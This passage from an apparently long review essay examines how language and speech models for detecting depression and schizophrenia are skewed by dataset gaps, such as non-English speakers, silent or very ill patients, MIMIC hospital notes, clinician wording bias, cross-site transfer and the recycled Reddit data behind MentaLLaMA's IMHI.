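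Attempts to fill the gaps with translation have had discouraging results so far. In one evaluation that Bucur and colleagues cite, large language models classified Arabic posts better in the original than in English translation. In another, automatic translation of suicide-related word lists into low-resource languages often introduced spelling errors and lost cultural meaning.

Bucur and colleagues attribute much of the variation in published scores to the resources each language has, because Japanese, Chinese and Arabic generally score well. Their own findings fit this explanation poorly, since depression scores are relatively low in French, German, Russian and Italian, which are also well-resourced languages. *This and that in depression* trained the same type of model separately on seven languages. The Filipino model had the highest F1 (0.71), ahead of English (0.63) and German (0.56),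 but its median F1 on resampled data was 0.62, so the ranking is uncertain.

### Patients who say very little

Even a dataset in the right language may leave out people whose illness makes them quiet. *Linguistic findings in persons with schizophrenia* (Ehlen, Montag and colleagues, 2023), a review of 143 articles, lists "poverty of speech" among the typical symptoms. Drifting off topic and similar disturbances are most common early in the illness and tend to decline, while sparse speech often persists.

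Language studies usually require a minimum amount of text from each person. The Facebook study of Black and White Americans required 300 words per person, and the largest Reddit depression dataset required 100 posts. These minimums make measurements more reliable but exclude people whose main symptom is a lack of words.

In *Cross-linguistic benchmarking of NLP metrics for psychosis research* (Stein, Bobrovskiy and colleagues, 2026), German-speaking patients with psychosis averaged 145 words per speaking task, and healthy controls averaged 232. Suppose that three in ten patients averaged 40 words and the rest averaged 190, which would give the same overall mean. If a minimum length excluded the quiet patients, the gap between patients and controls would shrink from 87 words to 42. A model trained on the remaining patients would have no examples of near-silence and would learn to associate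 illness mostly with unusual talk.

### Patients who are too ill to take part

*Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only* (2026) draws on recordings of 453 patients with schizophrenia and related disorders from ten countries. He, Kirdun and colleagues believe this is the largest such collection. They used the sound of the patients' voices to predict eight symptoms. Clinicians had rated the symptoms from 1 to 7 on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), the standard scale for schizophrenia, or on other scales whose scores the team converted.

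For seven of the eight symptoms, the models made larger errors with more severely affected patients. The models' predictions stayed within a narrow range and were too low for the sickest people. High scores were rare in the training data. According to He and colleagues, this is because very ill patients may be unable to give informed consent or complete the tasks, and some produce too little speech to analyse.

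In a small test on five new patients, clinicians rated three of them 5 out of 7 for hallucinations at the first visit. The model's predictions were 1.0, 1.4 and 1.2, close to the score for no hallucinations. Severity may not fully explain these low predictions, since a person can hear voices and still sound much like anyone else.

He and colleagues describe the models, whose errors were typically 1.5 points or less, as accurate enough to be useful. As on DAIC-WOZ, however, a weak model can still have a small error. The R² across participants ranged from 0.07 for odd mannerisms to 0.38 for unusual thoughts, so the models explained at most about two-fifths of the variation. These figures are probably optimistic, because the team chose the final model for each symptom by its error on the test set.

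They argue that errors at the severe end matter less for predicting relapse, because a severe relapse is usually obvious while small early changes are not. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test it on recordings made before and during relapses. A hospital measuring whether its sickest patients were improving would also need accurate scores at the severe end.

One way to include acutely ill people is to give them a short task, such as the three minutes of picture description per person in the *TOPSY* dataset. Its first-episode patients had taken antipsychotics for less than two weeks in their lives, and most for under three days. Such recordings are valuable because most patients in speech studies are already on medication, and a model trained on their speech may learn effects of the drugs.

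If only the sickest patients get a shorter task, a model could learn to associate the task itself with severe illness. In *Taking a look at your speech*, most participants completed a 20-minute interview, but untreated, acutely unwell patients only described three pictures for a minute each. Having everyone describe the same three pictures, and comparing only those descriptions, would avoid this.

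### Refusals and second diagnoses

When people refuse to be recorded, researchers have no speech from which to estimate how they differ from those who agree. Some people probably refuse for reasons related to their illness. Someone who believes that others are spying on them has reason to distrust a microphone, so speech about persecution may be under-represented, especially from people who hold such beliefs most strongly. Models would then learn from patients who trust researchers, and that trust may also make the patients sound more open and cooperative.

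Studies also exclude people with several conditions to keep the groups distinct. *An integrative NLP framework identifies multilevel linguistic phenotypes of schizophrenia across tasks* compared 104 Japanese patients with 101 healthy people. It left out anyone who had another of the project's target diagnoses, and anyone for whom taking part seemed too burdensome. Excluding other diagnoses makes it easier to attribute a difference in speech to schizophrenia, but clinics have to assess people who have depression, addiction and psychosis at the same time.

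Stein and colleagues found evidence that psychosis and depression are hard to tell apart by language even in separate groups of patients. Their Russian-speaking patients with psychosis averaged 93 words per task and those with depressive symptoms 96, compared with 184 for healthy controls. Across the study's 51 language measures, those that best separated psychosis from health also tended to separate depression from health (r = 0.85). A model trained only on speech from people with psychosis and healthy people could therefore mistake depression for psychosis, and a test on the same two groups would not detect the error.

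### Voices in a new language

A measure developed on patients who speak one language may not work for speakers of another. In *Vocal markers of schizophrenia* (2024), Parola, Jessen and colleagues trained voice models on 217 patients with schizophrenia and 221 controls who spoke Danish, German or Chinese. The models had an F1 of about 0.75 on new speakers of the same language, but performed substantially worse on speakers of a different language. Training on several languages together gave an F1 of about 0.50, roughly what random guessing would give with groups of equal size.

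An earlier version of the project, which Parola, Rybner and colleagues (2023) presented at a conference, also included Japanese and covered 231 patients and 238 controls. Performance on a new language was again close to chance, though models trained on several languages did slightly better, with an F1 between 0.55 and 0.60. The two reports overlap too much to count as independent confirmation.

The groups differed in clinic, patients and recording conditions as well as language. The depression models trained in Aachen did poorly in Oldenburg even though everyone spoke German. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need at least two clinics per language, so that they could compare a change of clinic alone with a change of both clinic and language.

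There are still good reasons to expect language to have some effect. In Mandarin, "ma" can mean "mother" or "horse" depending on its pitch, so speakers are less free to vary pitch with mood. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) argues that measures of pitch variation developed on languages like English are therefore likely to miss depression in Mandarin. It also cites a study in which slower speech went with more severe depression in English, Spanish and Dutch. A model can sometimes work in another language, as the Italian depression model described earlier did fairly well on one Chinese corpus, though not on another.

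Subject leakage, where the same speakers appear in both training and test data, can exaggerate the drop in performance across languages. In *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, leakage alone raised the F1 for Mandarin from 0.63 to 0.86. A team whose results in one language were inflated this way, and who then tested on new speakers of another, would wrongly attribute much of the difference to language. Parola and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on new participants both within and across languages.

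### Coherence and quantity

Coherence scores also vary between Danish, German and Chinese. In one comparison, 187 patients with schizophrenia and 200 matched controls described animations of moving triangles, and researchers calculated 14 published coherence measures from the transcripts. Only one measure, the similarity between sentences separated by one other sentence, gave consistent results across the three languages. On some of the others, patients scored lower than controls in German and Chinese but higher in Danish. A program that treated low coherence on those measures as a symptom would tend to flag healthy Danes more often than Danes with schizophrenia.

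The German part of that comparison had only 25 patients and 29 controls, so some of its results may be due to chance. The Danish reversal is harder to dismiss as chance, since it comes from the largest group, with 111 patients and 129 controls. Correlations between coherence and symptoms were also mostly inconsistent across languages and rating scales.

Stein and colleagues compared coherence with much simpler measures in 59 German-speaking and 31 Russian-speaking patients. In German, average sentence length correlated with the total symptom score at −0.28, so sicker patients tended to use shorter sentences. Only a few of the 51 measures had stronger correlations, including two types of coherence and some measures of how a speaker's words connect, and the strongest was about −0.31. In Russian, word count had a correlation of −0.35 with symptoms, and no measure had a stronger one.

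The amount of speech is therefore the best candidate so far for a measure that works in both languages, though it is not specific to psychosis. Its success may also depend on the tasks, which differed between the languages. The German speakers talked about times when they felt sad, afraid, angry or happy, while the Russian speakers described comic strips, explained how to assemble a chair and recalled a memorable present. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of language and task.

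Some possible signs of schizophrenia exist only in certain languages. The Japanese study found that patients used fewer case particles, short words placed after a noun to mark its role in the sentence. English has no direct equivalent, so a list of measures translated from English would omit them. Healthy Japanese speakers also drop these particles in casual conversation, so the measure may partly reflect how formal the interview felt.

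### Three new collections

Several groups are now recording more patients in more places. The DISCOURSE in Psychosis consortium has an interview script for use in several countries and languages, and *The DISCOURSE in psychosis (London Ontario)* (Cho, Balles and colleagues, 2026) describes its first dataset. Liu, Zhou and colleagues are building a Chinese database in Guangzhou, described in *Speech analytics across the schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (2026). The largest project is the Accelerating Medicines Partnership for schizophrenia (AMP SCZ), an international programme to predict what happens to people at high risk of psychosis.

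| Collection | People | Speech | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCOURSE, Ontario | 109 patients, 60 controls | Seven tasks in English, repeated after a year | Approved researchers, no commercial use |
| Chinese database | 300 patients planned, plus controls | Seven tasks in Mandarin, repeated after two weeks | Planned, after a change to the ethics approval |
| AMP SCZ | About 1,977 people at high risk, 640 controls | Speech samples from 43 sites in 13 countries | Through a US government archive |

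The Ontario participants talk about themselves, an important event, their mental health and a dream. They also describe pictures, tell a story from a series of drawings, and read a short story aloud before retelling it. Both the audio and the transcripts are available to researchers. The dataset records ethnicity, immigration status and the language spoken at home, so researchers can check for errors in particular groups, although some groups will be small.

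Cho and colleagues warn that most patients came from a clinic for early psychosis and were engaged in treatment. The study also excluded people who had been dependent on drugs or alcohol in the past year. About 76% of the patients were men, compared with 63% of the controls, so sex weakly predicts diagnosis in this sample.

The interview script contains two possible shortcuts like those in DAIC-WOZ. Interviewers offer a prompt such as "can you tell me more" after a pause of more than ten seconds, so these prompts can indicate which participants fell silent. Healthy people also give short answers to the questions about mental health because they have little to report. Deleting the interviewer's words would not remove this difference in answer length, so teams should also test their models without the mental-health section.

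By July 2025, Liu and colleagues had recorded more than 100 patients in Guangzhou, more than double the 40 to 50 people they describe as typical of Chinese studies. An app with an artificial voice asks about symptoms, so every patient hears the same questions. Patients then read a fable and sentences without real meaning, name animals, and describe facial expressions. They also read a text about hallucinations and delusions, based on interviews with 30 patients, and talk about their reactions to it.

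Legal guardians sign the consent forms for patients, which could let in people too ill to consent alone. Patients must score at least 60 on the full PANSS, which runs from 30 to 210, so the mildest cases do not qualify. But participants must be stable and cooperative, with at least nine years of schooling, and people with intellectual disability or hearing loss cannot take part. Participants must also speak fluent Mandarin, which excludes some Cantonese speakers in a region where Cantonese is widely spoken.

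*Speech and Language Markers as Longitudinal Predictors of Youth Mental Health* reports that research predicting young people's later illness from speech exists only in English and German. Studies that try to predict psychosis also have small samples, a problem that the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia (AMP SCZ) addresses. *Enabling FAIR data stewardship in complex international multi-site studies* describes the project's plan to follow 2,617 people aged 12 to 30 for two years. *Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia (AMP® SCZ)* lists recruitment in North and South America, Europe, Asia and Australia, but not in Africa.

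If psychosis develops as often as it did among the 34 New Yorkers in Bedi's study, about 290 of the people at high risk will become ill. That would be enough to test whether coherence or other measures predict psychosis across the whole group. But the 43 sites would average only about seven cases each, so a language spoken at only one or two sites would still have too few for a separate test.

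## Hospital notes: the same problem in clinical language processing

Recording patients takes years, but hospitals already hold millions of pages of notes about them. Researchers in clinical natural language processing train models on these notes to predict diagnoses, violence or self-harm. Zhang, Schoene and colleagues (2022), in *Natural language processing applied to mental illness detection*, found that health records supplied the text in only 6% of 399 studies, compared with 7% for interviews and 81% for social media. Clinical language processing relies heavily on one shared resource, much as depression research relies on DAIC-WOZ.

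### One hospital in Boston

MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a series of databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adults and 7,870 newborns who were in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. It has about two million notes, including nursing notes, radiology reports and discharge summaries, which describe a whole hospital stay. MIMIC-IV also covers the rest of the hospital and the emergency department. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes its text collection, which has 331,794 discharge summaries and 2.3 million radiology reports but no nursing notes. Their absence is a loss for psychiatry because nurses record how patients behave on the ward.

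Johnson and colleagues write that the cost and difficulty of removing identifying details often prevent hospitals from sharing notes. They combined hand-written rules with a neural network and replaced everything either one flagged with three underscores. The hospital's ethics board waived the requirement for patients' consent. Researchers who complete a training course and sign an agreement can download the notes.

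There are few alternatives to MIMIC. *Leveraging deep active learning to identify low-resource mobility functioning information* (2023) names MIMIC and n2c2, a set of notes released for competitions, as the two best-known sources. It prefers n2c2 because the notes come from 15 hospitals and institutes. But *Benchmarking Automated Clinical Language Simplification* (2020) traces the n2c2 notes to a hospital group in Boston, where the MIMIC notes also come from, and one n2c2 release includes 505 summaries from MIMIC-III. *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* reviewed 84 models for health records and found that most were trained on small, narrow datasets such as MIMIC-III or on general biomedical text.

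Because of its consent waiver, MIMIC doesn't miss patients who are too ill or too suspicious to agree to a recorded interview. But according to Brown University's *MIMIC-IV*, the core database excludes patients under 18 and those on an enhanced-protection list. The notes are in English and record care by doctors who follow American guidelines. In one group of 15,892 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, 81% were white and 83% spoke English. Many intensive-care patients are admitted for heart failure or an infection, so their notes may mention schizophrenia only as background. A model trained on these notes may learn little about how a psychiatrist would describe the illness.

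### What "Hurtful Words" measured

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, tested whether a language model trained on MIMIC treats groups of patients differently. They started from SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on MIMIC-III notes. Their opening example uses SciBERT before this extra training. The model completed a sentence about where staff sent a violent patient with "hospital" if the sentence called the patient white and "prison" if it called the patient Black. This bias therefore came from scientific text, not from MIMIC.

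For the main test, they took sentences such as "this is a 45 yo [blank] with a hx of schizophrenia" ("yo" is short for "year-old" and "hx" for "history") and had the model fill the blank with a word for a man or a woman. They scored each word as follows:

score = log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability of the word in the full sentence, and p₀ is its probability when the illness is hidden too. A positive score means that mentioning the illness makes the word more likely.

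For mental illness, SciBERT scored −0.41 for men and −0.16 for women, so it associated mental illness more with women. After training on MIMIC, the scores were 0.08 and −0.26, so it associated mental illness more with men. Scores for men and women differed significantly on two of eight topics before the training and on seven after it. Most of the topics occur more often in men's notes, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned the notes' associations. This doesn't explain the result for mental illness, since 51.6% of the MIMIC patients with that label were women.

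They then used the model for 57 prediction tasks. One was to predict death in hospital, and the other 56 were to predict each of 28 disease categories twice, once from all of a patient's notes and once from only the first. None of the tasks was a psychiatric diagnosis. The table shows how often recall differed significantly between groups. For ethnicity and insurance, Zhang and colleagues compared each group with whichever other group differed most from it.

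| Group | Tasks with a significant recall gap (of 57) | Gaps in this group's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 | 8 |
| English speakers | 7 | 2 |
| White patients | 4 | 3 |
| Black patients | 5 | 1 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 |
| Asian patients | 8 | 5 |
| Medicare patients | 33 | 28 |
| Medicaid patients | 20 | 4 |
| Privately insured patients | 15 | 1 |

With 57 tasks, about three gaps per row would reach significance by chance, so the rows for White and Black patients are weak evidence on their own. Many gaps by ethnicity and insurance remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The insurance gaps are the largest, but they may reflect age rather than bias. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, who have more chronic illness, and the models received each patient's age. A model that predicts illness more often in older people will find more of their true cases but also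 raise more false alarms. Specificity was nearly always lower for Medicare patients, which fits this pattern.

Zhang and colleagues used adversarial training to reduce the gender gaps. They trained a second network to predict a patient's gender from the first network's output, and trained the first to make this prediction harder. The number of tasks with a recall gap fell from 13 to nine, but the number with a specificity gap stayed at 20. A new classifier could still recover information about gender from the supposedly neutral output.

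### Newer audits

Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2022) also found gender bias for mental disorders in a similar model called ClinicalBERT and in an older set of word vectors (*Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*). The older vectors were more biased.

Soetan (2026) examined race and gender together in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from MIMIC-III and measured how the probabilities of words like "agitated", "refused" and "agreed" changed. Of 32 significant changes, 21 were in the opposite direction to the differences in word frequency in the notes. For example, "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 7.8 times in White patients' notes, but ClinicalBERT gave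 it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man.

The evidence is too weak to support Soetan's conclusion that most of the model's bias comes from the model rather than from the notes. If the model's changes had no relation to the word frequencies, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would still occur about one time in nine. The frequencies are also based on the race recorded in each patient's file, while the model learned only from the text, which may not mention race near "refused". "Agitated" never appears in the Asian patients' notes, which suggests that the counts come from a small sample.

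Recent audits also use MIMIC to test large language models. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models on 18,714 emergency cases based on MIMIC-IV, adding invented first names because the real ones had been removed. Whether a method reduced gender bias depended on the model. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises two other audits of emergency triage relevant to psychiatry. In one, a psychiatric history led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. In the other, stigmatising wording made models recommend less aggressive treatment, and the effect grew with the amount of such wording.

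### How clinicians describe patients

Researchers have counted stigmatising wording in records by searching for terms such as "refused", "noncompliant" and "claims". In *Negative Patient Descriptors*, Sun and colleagues found that Black patients at a Chicago medical centre had odds of having a negative description in their records 2.54 times those of White patients, after adjustment for health and background. Psychiatric News' *Negative Language in Medical Records More Common for Black Patients* reports that 8.2% of the 18,459 patients in the sample had such a description.

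Larger studies find a difference in the same direction. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, found stigmatising language in 2.5% of 48,651 admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients. Beach and colleagues searched 13 million notes about 1.5 million patients for words that cast doubt on the patient. HealthDay reports in *EHR notes reveal potential racial bias in doctors' perception of patient credibility* (2025) that 0.82% of the notes contained such words. According to Medical Economics, the odds of a note containing them were 29% higher for Black than for White patients, and 50% higher for words questioning a patient's competence. At these rates, a 29% increase is only about two extra notes per thousand, though a patient may accumulate many notes.

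These studies cover general medicine, but Zolezzi, Elamin and colleagues (2026), in *Words Matter*, read 300 mental-health notes from Qatar and found potentially stigmatising language in 62.7%. The figure is high partly because the study used a broad definition, which included phrases such as "known case of Bipolar I disorder" because they put the illness before the person. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of biased language, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

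In Qatar, stigmatising language showed no link to ethnicity, but only ten patients were Black and 13 White, too few to rule out a difference. It depended much more on the writer's profession, appearing in 68% of physicians' notes and four of the 20 by social workers. In the United States, *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* searched 15 million notes and instead found the highest rate, 1.7%, in those by social workers, counsellors and psychologists. A model could therefore use stigmatising words to infer the writer's profession. If social workers in one hospital mostly see the most severely ill patients, their vocabulary would become a shortcut for predicting severity there.

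### Negative sentences and schizophrenia

Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, provide the most relevant evidence on psychiatric notes. They studied the first psychiatric note from the emergency department for each of 29,005 patients at a large American medical centre. Of these patients, 8,114 were diagnosed with schizophrenia or a related disorder, and the others had depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder or a trauma-related disorder. The researchers used the language model Mistral to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative from the patient's point of view. In a check on 90 sentences, human readers agreed with 78% of the model's negative labels.

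On average, negative sentences made up 28% of the notes for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia and 22% for other patients. When Valentine and colleagues predicted the diagnosis without including the share of negative sentences, Black patients were significantly more likely than White patients to be diagnosed with schizophrenia. When they included it, the association with race was no longer significant. They take this as a sign that clinicians' bias contributes to the well-known racial gap in schizophrenia diagnoses.

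However, the share of negative sentences can hardly account for that gap, because it barely differs by race. The average for Black patients was 24%, about the same as for the whole sample, and race explained only 0.2% of the variation. The second analysis also allowed the effect of negative sentences to vary by race. Its race coefficient therefore probably applies only to patients with no negative sentences, and a racial gap could remain among everyone else. A high share of negative sentences raised the chance of a schizophrenia diagnosis more for Black patients than for White patients. The size of these effects is uncertain because the paper presents its results as odds ratios from a logistic regression, but the published statistics look like those of a linear regression.

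Symptoms could also explain the result. A psychiatrist who writes that a patient is paranoid and has stopped washing may be describing schizophrenia accurately, and Mistral would probably label the sentence negative. Valentine and colleagues think this explanation is less likely because Mistral refused to label some of the most explicit sentences. But it left fewer than 1% of sentences unlabelled, and the refusals they describe concern assault and self-harm more than psychosis. The psychiatrist also writes the note during the same visit as the diagnosis and may choose details that support it. Separating bias from symptoms would require an independent assessment of the same patients, perhaps by a clinician who hadn't read the note.

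### Moving a model to another hospital

Few teams test psychiatric models at a second hospital. *Machine Learning for prediction of violent behaviors in schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, a 2024 review, found no such test in the studies it covered. Menger, Spruit and colleagues had already carried out a good one in *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment* (2019). They trained separate models at psychiatric institutions in Utrecht and Rotterdam to predict violence in the first four weeks of an admission, using notes up to the end of the first day, and then tested each model at the other institution.

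Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, tested a model that detects self-harm in the short notes nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department. The model was developed in Melbourne and tested at a regional hospital 150 km outside the city. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* applied a model from a sleep clinic in Bern to MIMIC-IV.

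| Task | Trained in | Measure | Same hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Utrecht | AUC | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Violence | Rotterdam | AUC | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Self-harm | Melbourne | PR AUC | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Other illnesses of sleep patients | Bern | Macro F1 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

In Rotterdam, the local model identified 83 of 247 admissions with violence and the Utrecht model only 33. Differences in local vocabulary may be one reason. "Aggressive" was among the best predictors of violence at both sites, but Utrecht's list also included "door", "colleague" and "emergency medication", while Rotterdam's included "office", "staff" and "seclusion room". Some of these words reflect how staff had already reacted to a patient, much as Ellie's follow-up questions in DAIC-WOZ reflected an earlier answer. Patients in Rotterdam were also 12 years older on average and more often had substance-related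 disorders, so vocabulary may explain only part of the drop.

The self-harm model stayed accurate in Melbourne for four more years, so its age alone does not explain the drop at the regional hospital. The regional hospital's notes were twice as long, and more of its cases seemed to involve swallowing medication. The measure in the table, PR AUC, summarises precision at every level of recall. The ordinary AUC was 0.99 at both hospitals and did not show the drop, because fewer than 2% of patients had harmed themselves.

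Rozova and colleagues could match the original performance only by retraining on six years of labelled notes from the regional hospital. At their rate of 20 hours per 1,000 notes, labelling those notes would take about 3,800 hours. They give 6,320 hours, which corresponds to all ten years of their data. Adding the same notes to the Melbourne data worked less well, with a PR AUC of 0.81.

Some models do transfer between hospitals. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* trained a model at the MIMIC hospital that worked about as well at a second Boston hospital, although transfer in the other direction was less successful. The model also used diagnosis codes and medications, which vary less between hospitals than nurses' descriptions of agitated patients.

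### Who wrote the words

Models can use local habits as shortcuts in interviews, posts and notes. But clinicians write the notes, so a model learns how staff describe patients as well as how patients are. Clinicians often supply the label too, whereas in DAIC-WOZ it comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in themselves. When the same psychiatrist writes both the note and the diagnosis, a model can score well by reproducing that psychiatrist's habits, including any tendency to diagnose schizophrenia too readily in Black patients. Fields, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Governance for anti-racist AI in healthcare*, warn that psychiatric models may encode such tendencies instead of illness.

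Patients' own words reach the notes only when clinicians choose to write them down. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, a study of 600 notes, counted quotations of African American Vernacular English as a form of stereotyping. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* gives the example of a clinician who quoted a patient as saying that a wound had "busted open". Such a quotation can expose a patient to bias from both the clinician's view of the dialect and a model's unfamiliarity with it. Everyday wording in place of clinical terms also causes errors. The Melbourne model gave a self-harm probability of 0.0002 to a real case in which the nurse had written, with a typing error, that the patient had taken a lot of painkillers.

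Notes can also be in a different language from the one the patient speaks. In Qatar, staff write them in English whatever language they speak with the patient, and most of the patients in Zolezzi's study spoke Arabic. A model for English notes can therefore process the records of people whose languages have no speech dataset, but it can't learn from them how those people express distress in their own words.

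### Which remedies transfer

Researchers can apply multi-site testing directly to patients' speech. Menger's design is especially useful because it compares a local and an imported model on the same patients, which shows how much performance a clinic loses by importing one. However, recording new patients costs more than retrieving old notes, and the Australian result suggests that a small local sample may not be enough to retrain a model.

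Speech researchers could also report errors by group, but it is easier with hospital records, which usually include sex, race and insurance. Zhang and colleagues had about 30,600 patients for most tasks. DAIC-WOZ is far too small for the same comparison, and many social-media datasets don't record race.

Removing loaded terms from clinical notes doesn't transfer to patients' own speech. A clinician can replace "refused medication" with "did not take medication" and keep the fact without the judgement. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care*, plan a system to help home-care staff avoid stigmatizing language. But when a patient says "I'm worthless", the word may be the symptom, and deleting it would remove the evidence. The closest equivalent for interviews is to delete the interviewer's words. Even in notes, replacing words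 leaves other differences, such as which details a clinician records. Valentine and colleagues found that Black patients' notes had fewer sentences on average than those of other groups.

MIMIC's solution to the access problem, which relied on replacing names in the notes with underscores, would be hard to copy for recorded speech because removing names doesn't disguise the speaker's voice.

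## Large language models: old datasets and new sources of bias

A large language model such as GPT-4 learns from a vast amount of web pages, books and other text before it is used in psychiatry. A clinic with no training set of its own could in principle give the model a transcript and ask whether the speaker seems depressed. But researchers still depend on the old datasets, such as a few hundred interviews or posts from a few Reddit forums, when they tune a general model for mental health, test it, or use it to create artificial patients.

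### What 201 studies used

*Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, 2026) reviewed 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect mental health conditions in text. Of these, 148 (73.6%) concerned depressive disorders, 133 (66.2%) used social media or online forums, and 153 (76.1%) used English text. BERT was by far the most common model, with 124 studies (61.7%), while only ten used GPT-4. BERT must be trained on labelled examples before it can classify text, so most of these teams still needed labelled datasets, as earlier researchers had. Some specialised versions of BERT were also trained on familiar sources. MentalBERT, used in 21 studies, was trained on Reddit posts about mental health, and BioClinicalBERT, used in five, was trained on hospital notes from MIMIC-III.

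Many people now reserve the term "large language model" for systems that generate text, so the review mostly describes an earlier generation of models. Bleuze expects newer papers to change its findings only marginally. This is doubtful for the findings about which models researchers use, but more plausible for those about which datasets they use. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou et al., September 2026) still lists CLPsych 2015 and RSDD, the Twitter and Reddit collections built from announced diagnoses, among resources for detecting depression.

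Bleuze also found that 164 studies (81.6%) discussed bias or clinical usefulness, but most of this discussion was shallow. The review divides a project into five steps: choosing a problem, collecting data, defining the label, building the model and planning its use. Seventy-seven studies raised an issue at only one step, and 41 (20.4%) did so at three or more, including five that raised issues at every step.

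The most common topic, discussed in 60 studies, was class imbalance, meaning unequal numbers of ill and well examples. This can impair training, but it is unrelated to which people are in the data. Fifty-two studies discussed a mismatch between the people in the dataset and those the model was meant for, and five discussed fairness between groups. Most studies also gave readers little information to judge these problems. Only 43 described their participants' demographics, 11 of them including race, ethnicity or cultural background, and 122 did not report how many participants they had.

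The 81.6% is a generous count because it includes papers with only one sentence about the problem, even if that sentence claimed that the team had solved it. One person extracted the data from all 201 papers, so some of the smaller counts may be slightly off. None of the studies described a rigorous test in a realistic clinical setting.

### Tracing 105,792 examples to their sources

In *MentaLLaMA*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023) set out to build a model that explains its answers. They built the Interpretable Mental Health Instruction dataset (IMHI), in which each example has a post, a question such as whether the writer suffers from depression, and an answer with reasons. They tuned Llama 2, a general model from Meta, on about 72,000 examples and kept the rest for comparing versions and for testing. IMHI has about 105,000 examples covering eight tasks, but all of its posts come from ten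 existing datasets.

| Source dataset | Examples in IMHI | Share | Platform given | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWMH | 54,409 | 51% | Reddit | Automatic rule |
| MultiWD | 19,685 | 19% | Reddit | Human readers |
| IRF | 7,041 | 7% | Reddit | Human readers |
| SAD | 6,847 | 6% | Text messages | Human readers |
| T-SID | 4,797 | 5% | Twitter | Automatic rule |
| Dreaddit | 3,551 | 3% | Reddit | Human readers |
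| Loneliness | 3,521 | 3% | Reddit | Human readers |
| CAMS | 3,152 | 3% | Reddit | Human readers |
| DR | 1,838 | 2% | Reddit | Automatic rule |
| CLP | 951 | 1% | Reddit | Human readers |

There are more examples than posts because MultiWD includes about six questions per post and IRF includes two. Counting each post once leaves about 85,800 posts, 63% of them from SWMH.

*Suicidal Ideation and Mental Disorder Detection with Attentive Relation Networks* (2020) introduced SWMH, a dataset of 54,412 posts from five Reddit forums. IMHI labels each post by its forum, so a post in r/depression counts as depression and one in r/bipolar as bipolar disorder. But people in these forums also ask for advice about ill relatives, and a woman's post about her brother can be labeled with his disorder. The fifth forum is r/offmychest, where people share things that trouble them. It seems to supply the label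 "none", in which case a depressed person who posted there would count as having no disorder.

IMHI appears to include one small Twitter collection, CLPsych 2015, twice. It includes the collection directly, under the name CLP, and again through T-SID, a dataset of 4,800 tweets whose depression and PTSD tweets come from CLPsych 2015. Yang and colleagues list CLP as Reddit data, but the paper they cite for it, *CLPsych 2015 Shared Task* (Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues, 2015), describes Twitter users.

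This may have affected a test of whether the tuned model, MentaLLaMA, could handle unfamiliar data. Yang and colleagues removed four datasets, including T-SID, from the training set and retrained the model. Its larger version then scored 0.71 on T-SID, against 0.33 for ChatGPT. They write that they had excluded all Twitter data, but CLP was not among the four datasets they removed. If CLP does come from Twitter, the model had trained on posts from the same collection as many of the test tweets.

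Readers can also mistake IMHI for additional evidence. Hu and colleagues list IMHI and eight of its ten source datasets as nine separate resources, so a model that does well on all nine has been tested on many of the same posts twice.

### What tuning teaches a model

Yang and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the explanations. They gave it each post with its existing label, along with two explanations per class written by a human expert, and asked for a similar explanation. If a label is wrong, this procedure tends to produce a fluent justification of the error. ChatGPT's response sometimes contradicted the label, and experts then reviewed the example. Its responses agreed with more than 90% of the labels in seven of the datasets, but with fewer than 70% in T-SID.

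Three doctoral students in quantitative psychology also rated 200 of the explanations on whether they were coherent, reliable and professional in supporting their classifications, and the ratings were mostly favourable. The students could not establish whether the writer of a post was ill, because none of the ten sources includes a diagnostic interview.

The published scores give some idea of how much a model gains from tuning. They are weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 for each class and give larger classes more weight. The last column shows the best result from four small BERT-type models, each tuned on the relevant dataset.

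| Test set | ChatGPT, no examples | ChatGPT, a few examples | MentaLLaMA (13 billion weights) | Best small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Dreaddit | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
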